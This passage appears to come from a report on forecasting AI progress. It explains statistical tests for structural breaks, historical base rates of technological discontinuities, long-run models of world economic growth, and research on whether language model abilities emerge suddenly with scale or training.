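Searching for the break date makes the ordinary significance threshold far too lenient. Even a series with no break has places where several low gains happen to precede several high ones. A single date chosen in advance will seldom fall at such a place, but an analyst who tests every date and reports only the best one will find it whenever it exists. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so searching 30 dates gives a lower false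 alarm rate than 30 independent tests would, but the rate is still much higher than 5%.

Donald Andrews worked out the correct thresholds in 1993. The table gives the more accurate values from Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, for a single parameter that may change, such as the average gain:

| False alarms allowed | Date fixed in advance, mid-series | Search over the middle 70% | Search over the middle 90% |
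|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.69 | 7.12 | 8.13 |
| 5% | 3.79 | 8.68 | 9.71 |
| 1% | 6.63 | 12.16 | 13.17 |

The F of 6.4 in the example is nearly significant at the 1% level if someone named month 20 before seeing the data, but it is not significant even at the 10% level if a search picked that month. In this example F grows in proportion to the number of months, so an analyst who has to search for the date needs about 2.3 times as much data.

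Someone who sees a chart turn upwards and then tests for a break at the nearest famous release has used the data to choose the date, even without running a search program. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, made this objection to economists who believed that the trend of US output had broken after the war. They had examined the data before choosing the date, and conventional significance levels did not account for this. Christiano concluded that the evidence did not justify abandoning the assumption of an unbroken trend.

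Even the corrected thresholds are approximations that assume a long series. Hansen tested an equation for forecasting US output, with seven parameters that could change and about 200 quarters of data. His statistic was 27, just above the corrected 1% threshold of 26.72, so the chance of such a large value without a break seemed to be 0.8%. He then used a bootstrap, generating many artificial series that had no break but had errors like those in the real data, and running the whole search on each. The artificial series produced a statistic as large as the real one 10.6% of the time, so the break was no longer significant. Boldea and Hall recommend always using a bootstrap, even when published thresholds are available.

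Analysts of AI trends have a further reason to follow this advice. Andrews's thresholds assume that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the series, but time, the explanatory variable in a trend line, does not. Analysts can avoid the problem by testing the average of the gains, as in the example, or by simulating thresholds for the trend line itself.

The estimated date may also be very uncertain. For Hansen's output equation, the best estimate was the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another, which is more reliable for small breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which leaves out the best estimate. The variance of the noise around the equation also changed, falling to about a third of its former level in 1983. That break passed the bootstrap test easily, and the two methods gave intervals of about half a year and 13 years for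 its date. Researchers should therefore be cautious about linking a break to a particular event, even when they are confident that a break occurred.

The search for a break normally leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, because a few points are not enough to estimate a regime. In a 40-month series, it therefore cannot place a break in the last six months, which are the ones forecasters care about most. How soon a break can be detected as new data arrive is a separate question.

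### Several breaks, and segmented regression

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several unknown dates. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains that the method chooses the break dates that minimize the total squared error. Trying every combination of dates quickly becomes impractical, since five breaks can fall in a series of 40 points in more than half a million ways. But the same series contains at most 820 different segments, so the computer fits each segment once and then finds the best way of joining them. Extra breaks therefore add little computation.

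Adding breaks always improves the fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Bai and Perron test no breaks against one, then one against two, and so on until an additional break is not statistically significant. Each test adds a chance of a false positive, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each test when allowing up to five breaks, which keeps the risk of a false positive across the whole procedure to 5% or less.

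For many kinds of data, an analyst can find the largest break first and then look for others on either side of it. Casini and Perron report that this shortcut fails for breaks in a linear trend, so an analyst studying a chart of AI scores should estimate all the break dates together.

Segmented regression applies the same idea directly to the scores. It fits straight lines that meet at a breakpoint τ:

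score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before τ and b + c afterwards, with no jump in level at τ. Adding a constant d to all scores after τ allows for such a jump.

Analysts often decide whether a breakpoint is worth including with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which charges a penalty for every extra parameter:

BIC = n × ln(SSE ÷ n) + (number of parameters) × ln(n)

The analyst chooses the version with the lowest BIC. In the 40-month example, including the break lowers the first term by 6.2, and each extra parameter adds ln(40), or about 3.7. The version with the break has the lower BIC if the analyst counts only the second average as a new parameter, but not if the analyst also counts the date of the break, which raises the penalty to 7.4.

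It seems right to count the date as a parameter, since the analyst chose it to fit the data. With 40 points, the version with a break must then reduce the squared errors by about 17%, close to the 19% that the 5% sup-F threshold requires. The match is only rough, because the usual justification for the BIC doesn't hold when there was no break and so no true date for the estimate to approach. Hamilton points out that the same problem affects comparisons between one regime and two in a Markov-switching model. If the two averages are equal, the switching probabilities have no effect on the data, and the usual justifications for the ordinary likelihood-ratio test and the BIC don't apply.

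### What each model needs from the data

A Markov-switching model needs data with repeated switches. The official US business-cycle dates from 1947 to 2004 include 184 quarters of expansion and ten switches from expansion to recession. Dividing 10 by 184 gives a switching probability of about 5% a quarter, which matches the 0.95 probability of staying in expansion in Hamilton's table. Even with ten switches, statistical uncertainty leaves a range of about 3% to 10% for the switching probability.

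A break test can work with a single change, as long as the change is large compared with the noise and there is enough data on both sides of it. The test doesn't need any assumption about how often changes occur, but it gives no probability of another one. Hamilton finds this unsatisfactory, because the break must have had some cause that people could not fully predict, and a complete model should assign probabilities to such causes. He also asks how anyone is supposed to forecast using a model with fixed breaks.

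The Markov-switching model can represent a permanent break as a special case, in which the probability of staying in the new regime is 1 and the series never leaves once it enters. Hamilton argues that a value below 1 is often more natural. For example, a government that has changed its economic policy can change it back. For AI, the better assumption depends on what caused the switch. Developers don't lose a new training method once they have learned it, but the gains from it can run out, and a surge of investment can end.

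The choice greatly affects long forecasts. Suppose an analyst is certain that the invented index is now in the fast regime. If the break is permanent, the expected gain stays at 1.3 points a month indefinitely. With the transition matrix above, the expected monthly gain falls to 1.2 points in two years and keeps drifting towards the long-run average of 1.1. If the analyst is instead certain that the index is still in the slow regime, the expected monthly gain in two years is 0.9 points rather than 0.7, only because the matrix includes a chance of switching to the fast regime.

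AI data are poorly suited to any of these methods. A trend usually rests on a few dozen models, which come out at irregular intervals and have noisy scores. The frontier also cannot fall, so its monthly gains are often zero and occasionally large, unlike the evenly scattered noise that the simple formulas assume. If one model's measured score is too high, that month's gain is too large and the next one too small, so neighbouring gains are not independent. Analysts can partly address these problems by fitting dated scores instead of monthly gains and by using simulations to set their thresholds, but neither step adds more switches to the data.

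### How likely is another switch?

If the 40-month series really did change after month 20, its slow regime lasted 20 months, which suggests a switching probability of 1 in 20, or 5%, a month. But a single switch is too little data to estimate that probability precisely. If the true probability were only 0.13%, slow regimes would last 66 years on average, but there would still be a 2.5% chance of a switch within 20 months. If it were 18%, they would last less than six months on average, but there would still be a 2.5% chance of one lasting at least 20 months.

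The data contain even less information about a return to slow progress, because nobody has seen one. The best-fitting probability of staying in the fast regime is exactly 1, which would make the change permanent. But even if the chance of leaving were as high as 15% a month, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no switch in 20 fast months. The probability that the fast regime lasts another two years could therefore be anywhere from about 2% to 100%.

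An analyst can get a single probability by adding a prior, a judgment made before seeing the data. If the analyst considered all values of the monthly switching probability equally likely beforehand, the 20 fast months imply a 55% chance that the regime ends within two years. Another analyst might start with a stronger belief that regimes last, equivalent to having already seen 98 fast months without a switch. The same data then imply a 17% chance. The data cannot settle this disagreement, because both analysts saw the same 20 months with no switch.

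Any precise probability of a future switch in AI progress, such as a 30% chance that the pace changes next year, has to rest mostly on a prior, on knowledge of what drives progress, or on comparison with other cases. The estimate may still be sensible, but a good statistical fit to past AI scores is not a reason to trust it. In principle, a model could let the switching probability depend on something observable, such as research spending. Hamilton notes that researchers who have tried this in economics often have too few transitions to estimate the effect accurately.

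A future change may also lead to a regime that nobody has seen before. A two-regime model can only switch between its two averages, so it assigns no probability to a third, much faster pace. The statistician Siddhartha Chib proposed a model in which a series moves forward through new regimes and never returns to an old one. To forecast with such a model, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann estimated the sizes of past breaks and the lengths of past regimes, and used these estimates to predict later breaks and regimes. Their approach needs data on several breaks, so an analyst who has seen only one in AI would have to take the others from the history of other technologies.

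## How often have technologies jumped in the past?

A forecaster who has seen at most one or two breaks in AI progress can look to other technologies to judge how common breaks are. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, searched the history of technology for such breaks in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers extended until 2020. The investigation covers trends in subjects from pyramids to superconductors. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary by one of the main researchers, first gives the number of trends as 37, but the project's tables list 38.

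### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, ran image searches for graphs with abrupt changes and, according to Discover magazine, offered $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. They then looked for metrics with usable data, but such data often didn't exist. About fifty suggestions remain unexamined or only partly examined.

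At each data point, the researchers estimated how fast the metric had been rising, assuming linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly had another shape. They calculated how many years the new point's gain would have taken at that rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. In the example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a metric that had been rising by 2 units a year gains 200 units in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a metric that stayed flat for a century and then caught up with its old trend line would have no discontinuity.

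AI Impacts counted discontinuities of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. A researcher also judged whether each one clearly departed from an established trend, and called it "robust" if it did. A jump of 150 years isn't very surprising if the earlier record is a few scattered points, since many different lines would fit them. Of the 88 discontinuities, 20 were robust, and 14 of those were also large.

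The researchers usually waited for two unusually fast points in a row before accepting that a trend had a new, faster rate, so a change in slope could count as one or two jumps.

### The ten largest clear cases

Ten events account for the 14 large, robust discontinuities, because one event can affect several metrics.

| Event | Metric | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
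| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
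| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Five other events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused robust jumps of between 10 and 100 years. A technology's fame was a poor predictor of whether it caused a jump. The researchers found no jump in US syphilis deaths after penicillin was introduced, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin caused at most a moderate jump in a noisy record. The clearest effect of the printing press was faster growth in book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

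### The transatlantic telegraph

Until 1858, a message could cross the Atlantic only as fast as a ship. Grace gives the record steamship speed as 14 knots, at which a crossing took about nine days. In August 1858, operators sent a 98-word message from Queen Victoria through the first cable in about 16 hours.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* compares average speeds for a 140-character message, a length it describes as somewhat arbitrary. The cable carried the Queen's message at about six words an hour, so 140 characters, or roughly 25 words, would have taken four hours. A 14-knot ship takes nine days to cover about 3,000 nautical miles. Crossing the same distance in four hours means a speed of 750 knots, more than 50 times as fast as the ship. On these rough figures, a discontinuity of 2,085 years implies that ships had been gaining about a third of a knot a year.

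Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster than the cable for messages over about 1,400 words, but this threshold depends on which message is used to measure the cable's speed. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours. At that rate, the cable would have beaten a nine-day ship for messages of up to about 3,200 words.

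The first cable failed within weeks, and there was no lasting connection until 1866. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) used a broader metric, the rate at which a system carries data multiplied by the distance it covers. It found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015, so neither cable appears as a jump. AI Impacts has since acknowledged errors on the page but thinks they are unlikely to change this conclusion. Telegraphs already worked on land, so the ocean cable was a large advance only for messages that had to cross an ocean.

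### What the jumps had in common

Four of the ten events were records for crossing the Atlantic, and Grace suggests that this is because an ocean creates a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*, a modified bomber made the crossing in 1919 at an average speed of 106 knots, around four times the liners' record. The record jumped that day because it hadn't reflected the previous sixteen years of fairly steady improvement in aircraft.

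The threshold was even sharper for missiles. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to cross was bound to break the Atlantic speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted this jump, even though the record for Atlantic crossings showed no sign of it.

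Nuclear weapons and the new superconductors depended on recent discoveries in basic science. The Great Eastern and the Paris Gun were built less because of new knowledge than because somebody wanted an extreme object. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, and its owners never filled its holds. The German army built the Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles high, mainly to frighten Parisians.

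Discontinuities were more common in metrics of product features that were desirable but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 metrics of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The three metrics closest to overall value, such as the real price of books, had none, although these were also the hardest to measure.

Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. By Grace's quick count, 15 trends had such a change, and in 14 of them at least one came at the same time as a discontinuity. That is 14 of the 20 trends with a discontinuity, compared with at most one of the 18 without. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but says that someone should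 check this before relying on it.

Sparse records may explain part of the pattern. If progress speeds up just after one record and the next record comes ten years later, the new record will look like a jump even if the technology improved a little every year.

### AlexNet and chess programs

The study includes two AI trends, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. AlexNet, a neural network, mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. Every other entrant since the competition began in 2010 had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress when measured by the raw error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. With only two earlier years of data, the researchers couldn't tell which scale was right.

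AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. Progress was so regular that a jump in 2008, equal to four years of progress at the usual rate, stands out. The jump was partly an artefact, because the Swedish association that compiled the ratings moved some programs to faster computers at about the same time as a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

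A ten-year discontinuity is a very high threshold for AI. If time horizons double every six months, it would take 20 doublings at once, or a millionfold increase. The two cases are therefore weak evidence about the smaller jumps that matter for safety planning. A jump of AlexNet's size in 2012 would have left a developer who had scheduled a safeguard for 2016 badly unprepared.

### What base rate does the study support?

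Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. People suggested these trends because they suspected a jump, so the sample can't show how often technologies jump in general, and AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound. Grace still came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because the researchers found many where they weren't looking for them. The search may also have missed some jumps, since it covered only part of the history of many trends.

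The counts depend heavily on which trend the researchers treated as normal. The Great Eastern was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But the largest Royal Navy ships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that keeps steepening until it becomes vertical, in this case in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early, and all 17 discontinuities in the navy's ships disappear. The counts depend just as much on the choice of metric. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight, but the researchers found no clear improvement in the cost of an explosion of a given size.

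A jump in a metric may also have little immediate effect. Korzekwa (2022) argues in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that the first version of a technology almost always has little practical use. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first non-stop flight across it ended in a crash landing in Ireland. Nuclear weapons were an exception. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little material to experiment with, so its engineers solved many of the practical problems before their first test.

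This is only partly reassuring, because Korzekwa also finds that improvement often speeds up after the first version appears. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented in 1960. Korzekwa describes these patterns as impressions from the case studies and thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

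The historical counts are even harder to turn into a probability for AI. On average, a trend had one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, but such discontinuities also made up 1.4% of new data points. If an AI benchmark sees ten new records a year, the chance of at least one such jump in a given year is 0.1% based on the yearly rate and 13% based on the rate per data point. The historical data can't show whether calendar years or new records are the better unit for a field that moves as fast as AI.

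The study does support the weaker conclusion that smooth progress is a reasonable default for a single metric over a few years. Even among trends that people picked as likely to jump, about two thirds had no clear jump equal to a century or more of progress, and on average only 14% of a trend's total progress came from such jumps. The study didn't count jumps of one or two years, so it gives no base rate for them.

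### World output as a series of growth modes

The world economy has a much longer record than any single technology, but it has changed regime only a few times, if at all. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world output since two million BC as a series of modes, each with a constant doubling time. The figures here are from a 2000 revision. Hanson used 54 estimates of output, most of them by the economist Brad DeLong, who derived the older ones from population estimates.

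In Hanson's preferred version, an old mode x and a new mode y combine as follows:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two simply add up. A large a makes the transition abrupt, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson obtained these values:

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant | Doublings of output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
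| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The value of a was 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, but only 0.094 for the switch to industry. This low value is why the model puts the midpoint of the industrial transition as late as 2020, and why actual output was still doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

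Each new mode in the table grew about 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Hanson calculated that if another mode followed with a similar speed-up, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The timing was less clear. If each mode adds a similar number of doublings to output, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, but a different way of counting the doublings gave 2067 or 2075. Hanson concluded that a dramatic change was very likely within a century if faster modes are possible and the next transition resembles earlier ones.

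That is a lot to infer from two transitions, though Hanson also used the growth of animal brains as a third, looser comparison. A simple sum of four exponential modes fitted the data almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it implied a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. Output grew 37-fold during the twentieth century. When Hanson refitted the models to data up to 1900, the sum predicted 35-fold growth for that century and his preferred model predicted 22-fold.

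Later growth has also been slower than the preferred version implies. Its formula gives a doubling time of about 13 years around 2010, but output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

### World output as one accelerating process

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single rule to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Without its random shocks, the rule is:

growth rate = s × output^B

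Here s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. In the online discussion of Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman estimates B at about 0.55. Each doubling of output then makes growth 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. The latest doubling took 19 years, so the next ones would take 13, 9 and 6 years. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years.

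Roodman shows that this behaviour follows from standard growth theory if people can invest in technology as they invest in machines. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If a generation of investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and better technology makes each twice as productive. The next generation can then invest four times as much, which triples all four and raises output ninefold.

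The full model adds random shocks that affect all later growth. Roodman ran 10,000 simulations forward from 2019, and the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He doesn't expect infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable. When he added exhaustible natural resources to a related model, the explosion turned into a collapse.

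Roodman also checked whether the industrial revolution could be ordinary noise around this one trend. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and similar tests for 1870 and 1913 put output above the 90th. If the model were correct, the chance of results that high on three dates chosen in advance would be one in a thousand. Roodman tested 14 dates, and the chance of three such results in a row somewhere among them is about 1%. This is still fairly strong evidence of a break, and Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth probably departed from the earlier pattern. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

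### Why the same history fits both models

Garfinkel doubts that the ancient data can support either model. He argues that population figures for most of the world before 1800 are guesses, and that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%. When he fitted a rule like Roodman's to population data up to 1700, B came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. As population rose 200-fold, growth would have slowed by about two thirds at the lower value and become 14 times as fast at the upper value.

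Garfinkel considers a few large transitions at least as plausible as smooth acceleration, because foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew in different ways. For example, nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital, and farming societies did almost no organised research. But he suspects that growth within each era was too irregular to fit Hanson's exponential curves.

One participant in the discussion replied that the acceleration is obvious over long enough periods. If output grew fivefold between AD 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, far more than the uncertainty in the data allows. The participant conceded that if the estimate for AD 0 were wrong by enough that output only doubled by 1500, a constant rate would imply a much more believable 100-fold rise over those 10,000 years. The evidence for acceleration before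 the industrial era therefore depends heavily on the AD 0 estimate.

The two models are close on Hanson's numbers. Output doubled 8.9 times in the hunting mode, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times in the switch to farming. Output doubled another 7.6 times in the farming mode before the growth rate doubled 7.2 times in the switch to industry. The ratio of growth-rate doublings to output doublings is 0.89 for the first step and 0.95 for the second, so a smooth curve with B at about 0.9 would pass close to both.

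The models differ mainly in how growth behaved between the steps. In Hanson's model, the growth rate stayed constant throughout the farming era, while with Roodman's B of 0.55 it would have increased about 18-fold. Accurate data for those millennia could easily distinguish the two, but none exist.

In the model where growth speeds up with the size of the economy, the slow growth since 1990 is either evidence against the model or a sign that something has changed. In the model where growth comes in modes, a long steady period is normal and is little help in predicting when the next mode will begin. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes a third position, which is to rely on neither model but still assign some probability to explosive growth, because growth has sped up greatly before and nobody fully understands why.

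## Do AI models gain abilities suddenly as they are trained and scaled up?

Researchers can train a small language model hundreds of times from different random starting points and inspect the network at every stage. This lets them check whether a sudden jump would happen again, which nobody can do with economic history. Much of this work concerns emergence, when larger models show an ability that smaller ones seemed to lack. A related question is whether a single model gains its abilities suddenly during training.

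### Arithmetic at 13 billion parameters

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent cases of sudden gains in ability. They compared models by training compute, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. In practice, this meant that scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models' flat scores would not have predicted the rise.

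One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Scores stayed close to zero up to the version with 6.7 billion parameters, then rose sharply for the 13-billion-parameter version, which took only about twice as much compute to train. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but at about five times as much compute as GPT-3.

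Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. The version of DeepMind's Gopher with 7 billion parameters scored about 25%, and the one with 280 billion scored well above that. The larger version used more than 40 times as much compute and there was none in between, so it is unclear from these results whether the score would have jumped or climbed steadily. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that a chart with enough intermediate sizes might look smooth, but points out that the rise still couldn't have been predicted from the flat part.

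The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. An ability may also still be within reach even if performance stays flat as models grow. GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be why. PaLM later passed at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

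### Making the jump disappear

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the correct answer to a sum is 8734. Exact match, a common metric, gives both 8735 and 12 a score of zero. Token edit distance instead counts the tokens that need to be changed, added or removed to correct the answer. If each digit is one token, 8735 needs one edit and 12 needs four.

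Exact-match scoring counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct, so the accuracies of the individual tokens multiply, as they do in a chain of steps. If accuracy per token on a five-token answer rises from 50% to 70% and then to 90%, the expected number of errors falls by one each time, but exact-match accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match scores on longer answers showed the familiar jump, but when the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. The smaller models had scored zero partly because the tests were short. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a 100-problem test about 90% of the time. With more test problems, every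 model did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for which Wei had labelled the emergent abilities by hand. More than 92% of the labelled cases appeared under two of the collection's 39 main scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if most tasks use those two scores, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. They also warn that the search for emergence was very wide. About 220 tasks, 40 scores and ten families of models make 88,000 combinations, and some of those would probably show a jump by chance. A search over every possible break date has the same problem.

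Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But the share of images rebuilt within a fixed error limit rose abruptly. The choice of score can therefore produce a jump without any sudden change in the models. This doesn't prove that every jump arises this way, and they explicitly don't claim that it does.

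### Which jumps survive a continuous score?

Wei replies that people often care only about the exact answer, and that any rule for partial credit is arbitrary. Under edit distance, for example, 8735 and 1734 are equally close to 8734, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 7,000. This is a fair defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't show that anything changed abruptly inside the models.

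The better reply is that some jumps remain under other scores. Wei and colleagues found that three BIG-Bench tasks kept their jumps under every available score, including several that give partial credit. But some of those scores can themselves jump. BLEU, often used to grade translations, counts matching runs of up to four words, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four. Stronger evidence comes from a task that has models convert between ordinary spelling and the phonetic alphabet. On that task, even the loss on the correct answer, a continuous measure, bends sharply at the scale where the jump occurs. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the literature still shows discontinuities under continuous scores.

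A continuous score can also mislead, by rising when the ability has not improved. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answer fell steadily as models grew, but the loss on the wrong answers fell too, because larger models made less extreme predictions. The two losses diverged only at about the scale where accuracy rose.

The Brier score has a similar weakness. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. On a four-option question, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model that gives 100% to one option picked at random averages 1.5. A model could therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 by spreading its probability evenly, without learning any answers.

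*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported a version of this on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, C-Eval. The Brier score improved early in training, but it was no better than 0.75 until accuracy also began to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to remove LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks, so part of that smooth improvement may have come from LaMDA becoming less confident in wrong answers, without knowing more of the right ones. Their result for GPT-3's arithmetic doesn't have this problem, because edit distance measures the answers themselves.

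### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du and colleagues also proposed a different horizontal axis, pretraining loss. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. When they plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on almost the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly if both had the same loss.

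On eight of the test sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, the grade-school word problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of those problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. For MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers found the same threshold using a continuous score, the probability that models gave to the correct option.

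At the threshold, the slope of score against loss changes, but the score itself does not jump. The result is less general than four matching thresholds might suggest, because the tests amount to two kinds of exam in two languages. The value 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer. The relation also covers models straight after pretraining, whereas o1 and o3 became much more capable through reinforcement learning with almost no change in loss.

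*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in much simpler models, which had to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models gained each ability after fewer training examples, but models of nearly every size gained it at about the same loss. If dangerous abilities also appear at a threshold loss, that would support Pachocki's proposal to base safety limits partly on loss, though a developer can only locate the threshold after some model has crossed it.

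### The same training run, repeated

Charts of ability against model size usually show one model at each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used a task small enough to train 200 models at each size. They trained transformers, the standard design for language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets, among other things, the network's initial values.

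At many sizes the results split into two clusters. Some runs could handle the longer sums and others mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. An invented example shows how this can look like a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%:

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
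| Small | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The chance of success and the average score both rise steadily, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between the medium and the large model. Someone who trains one model at each size will probably see a jump, and the size at which it appears will depend partly on luck. Zhao and colleagues found that performance jumped sharply with size for some random seeds and rose in an almost straight line for others, although all the models had the same training data and settings.

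The distribution did change abruptly in one way, when highly successful runs appeared once the networks had at least three layers. Most runs began to succeed only at a larger size, so a chart with one run per size would probably have overestimated how large a model must be to learn the task.

The runs still fell into two clusters when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the clusters don't come from the exact-match scoring.

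Training a real language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so the researchers instead took models from the Qwen2.5 family, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to 0%. With 10% MMLU questions, one group of runs scored close to 0% and another scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level in every run with only 10% MMLU questions.

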